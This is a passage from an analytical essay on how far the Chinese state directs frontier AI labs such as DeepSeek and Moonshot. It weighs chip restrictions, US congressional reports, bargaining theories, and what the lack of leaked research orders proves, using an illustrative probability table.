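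Beijing is partly responsible for the shortage. Chinese officials have held back H200 chips that Washington had approved, and Reuters' sources say that computing power inside China can't make up for what Moonshot stands to lose abroad. So the Chinese state is probably slowing some frontier research. It seems to be doing this to help Chinese chipmakers, not because of any view about the research itself.

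### Are the labs instruments of a national strategy?

Many American politicians think the spread of Chinese open-weight models is a state strategy. The November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security and China committees calls it a deliberate Chinese effort to make other countries dependent. The committees' chairmen point out that the State Council told officials to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

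Democrats have taken a similar view. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the China committee, joined its Republican chairman in a report that called DeepSeek a "deeply troubling reflection" of the Chinese Communist Party's strategy, according to South Asian Herald's *Congressional Report Flags China’s DeepSeek AI as Major U.S. National Security Threat*. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, adds the economic argument that cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and laboratories, where their use produces specialised data that American labs would find hard to get.

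The labs' conduct fits the official plans well, but the timing fits less well. Liang had committed DeepSeek to open models by July 2024, when his hedge fund was its only source of money and it had never been invited to meet the premier. The number of labs also counts against the view that the state directs them. Liang complained to investors that far too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model, which spread resources thin. If the state ran the labs, it would presumably have merged some of them by now.

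Officials spent the summer of 2026 discussing limits on foreign access to the best models, which also fits the theory poorly. The chairmen explain this by treating cheap access as the first stage and restriction as a later one, when foreign users can no longer easily leave. That could happen, but if opening and closing models are both part of the plan, it's hard to think of anything Beijing could do that would count against the theory.

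CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues more carefully, separating cases where the Party uses AI systems directly from dependence that grows "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Such dependence is a good reason for Americans to worry about Chinese models even if the labs choose all of their own research. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the House's China committee for the America First Policy Institute, describes Chinese AI companies as "sparked by promises of fortune" before he mentions the Party. Profit would explain a lot of what the labs do, even without a state plan.

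### Does Beijing guard an asset that it doesn't run?

Naughton's account of officials who wait for winners and then watch them closely points this way, and ChinaTalk's portrait of DeepSeek is similar. Liang follows his own agenda, while the Party keeps a power to coerce him that a small lab could never match. This helps explain why researchers need permission to go on holiday abroad but can spend half their working time on whatever interests them. Officials who value the researchers' knowledge have reason to keep them in China, but little reason to choose their research topics.

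Chips are the hardest thing for this reading to explain, because a state protecting a valuable lab wouldn't be expected to keep good chips from it while American labs pull ahead. A partial answer is that, according to ChinaTalk, Liang himself treats the move to Chinese hardware as inevitable and sees value in helping Beijing with it. On that view, officials are protecting the chip industry as well as the labs, and they put the chip industry first when the two conflict. This seems right, but it means the state is doing more than protecting the labs.

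### Do the labs bargain with the state?

Milhaupt and Zheng's idea of capture suggests that companies shape policy as well as obey it. The best recent example is the October draft of the export rules, which was much milder on open weights than the limits officials had proposed to the labs that summer. Labs also helped write the tests their chatbots have to pass, and city governments have their own reasons to side with a lab.

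The companies have done badly in other negotiations. They got a small fraction of the H200s they asked for, the founders of Manus lost their sale to Meta, and the travel curbs reportedly spread to executives' families with no known concession in return. Milhaupt and Zheng's own theory, in which companies win favours by serving the leaders' goals, can explain some of this. Companies would have little to bargain with when they want something the leaders see as a security risk.

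The guarded-asset reading best fits the known facts about the labs' research aims. The bargaining reading explains more about how officials write the rules. The congressional reading is most useful for explaining what Beijing hopes to gain from the labs' success, and it has the least support as an explanation of who picks the projects.

### How much the silence proves

The public evidence for these conclusions has large gaps. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes 718 leaked censorship orders that the video company LeTV received between 2017 and 2020, or about one every two days on average. China Digital Times, a site that collects such orders, published them years later. The orders concerned videos, not research, but they show that a company can receive instructions constantly while outsiders see hardly any of them.

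The more often research orders would leak, the more the lack of reports about them counts as evidence against state direction. Suppose that direction and supervision start out equally likely, that a state directing the labs would have given five research orders since early 2025, that a state only supervising them would have given none, and that the press never reports an order that didn't happen. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

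| Chance that any one order leaks | Chance that all five stay secret | Probability of direction after hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 44% |
| 10% | 59% | 37% |
| 30% | 17% | 14% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

The absence of reported research orders is very weak evidence that none were given if such orders rarely leak, and nearly conclusive if half of them do. Nobody knows the true rate. Plenty of informal guidance on travel, American investors, Nvidia chips and data centres has come out since 2025, so the rate is probably not tiny. But those instructions reach suppliers, bankers and relatives, any of whom might talk to a reporter. An order about research could stay among a founder, a few senior staff and an official, and under the travel rules those staff would have a lot to lose by talking. The rate for research orders is therefore likely to be lower, perhaps much lower.

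The labs rarely comment on stories about the state, and a founder who complained in public would be criticizing the people who approve his travel, his chips and his share listing. Liang's remarks at the leaked meeting are the closest thing to a candid account, but he was speaking to investors he wanted to reassure. The Low Down also published only selected answers and described the transcript as "more sensitive in some areas", so it may have left out his most political remarks.

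A large state project in a lab would be harder to hide than an order. If a ministry took over a third of a lab's chips, hundreds of people would notice, the lab's next model would probably come late, and rivals would hire some of the annoyed researchers. No such story has emerged about a frontier lab, which is decent evidence against large-scale direction but poor evidence against a small team doing secret work or a founder quietly dropping an idea that he expected officials to dislike.

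The American curbs will make the evidence harder to interpret. Moonshot is reportedly planning talks about training on Chinese chips, because it may soon have nothing better. If Kimi K4 comes out in 2027 trained on Huawei's processors, outsiders will struggle to tell whether Moonshot lacked better chips or was following Beijing's orders.
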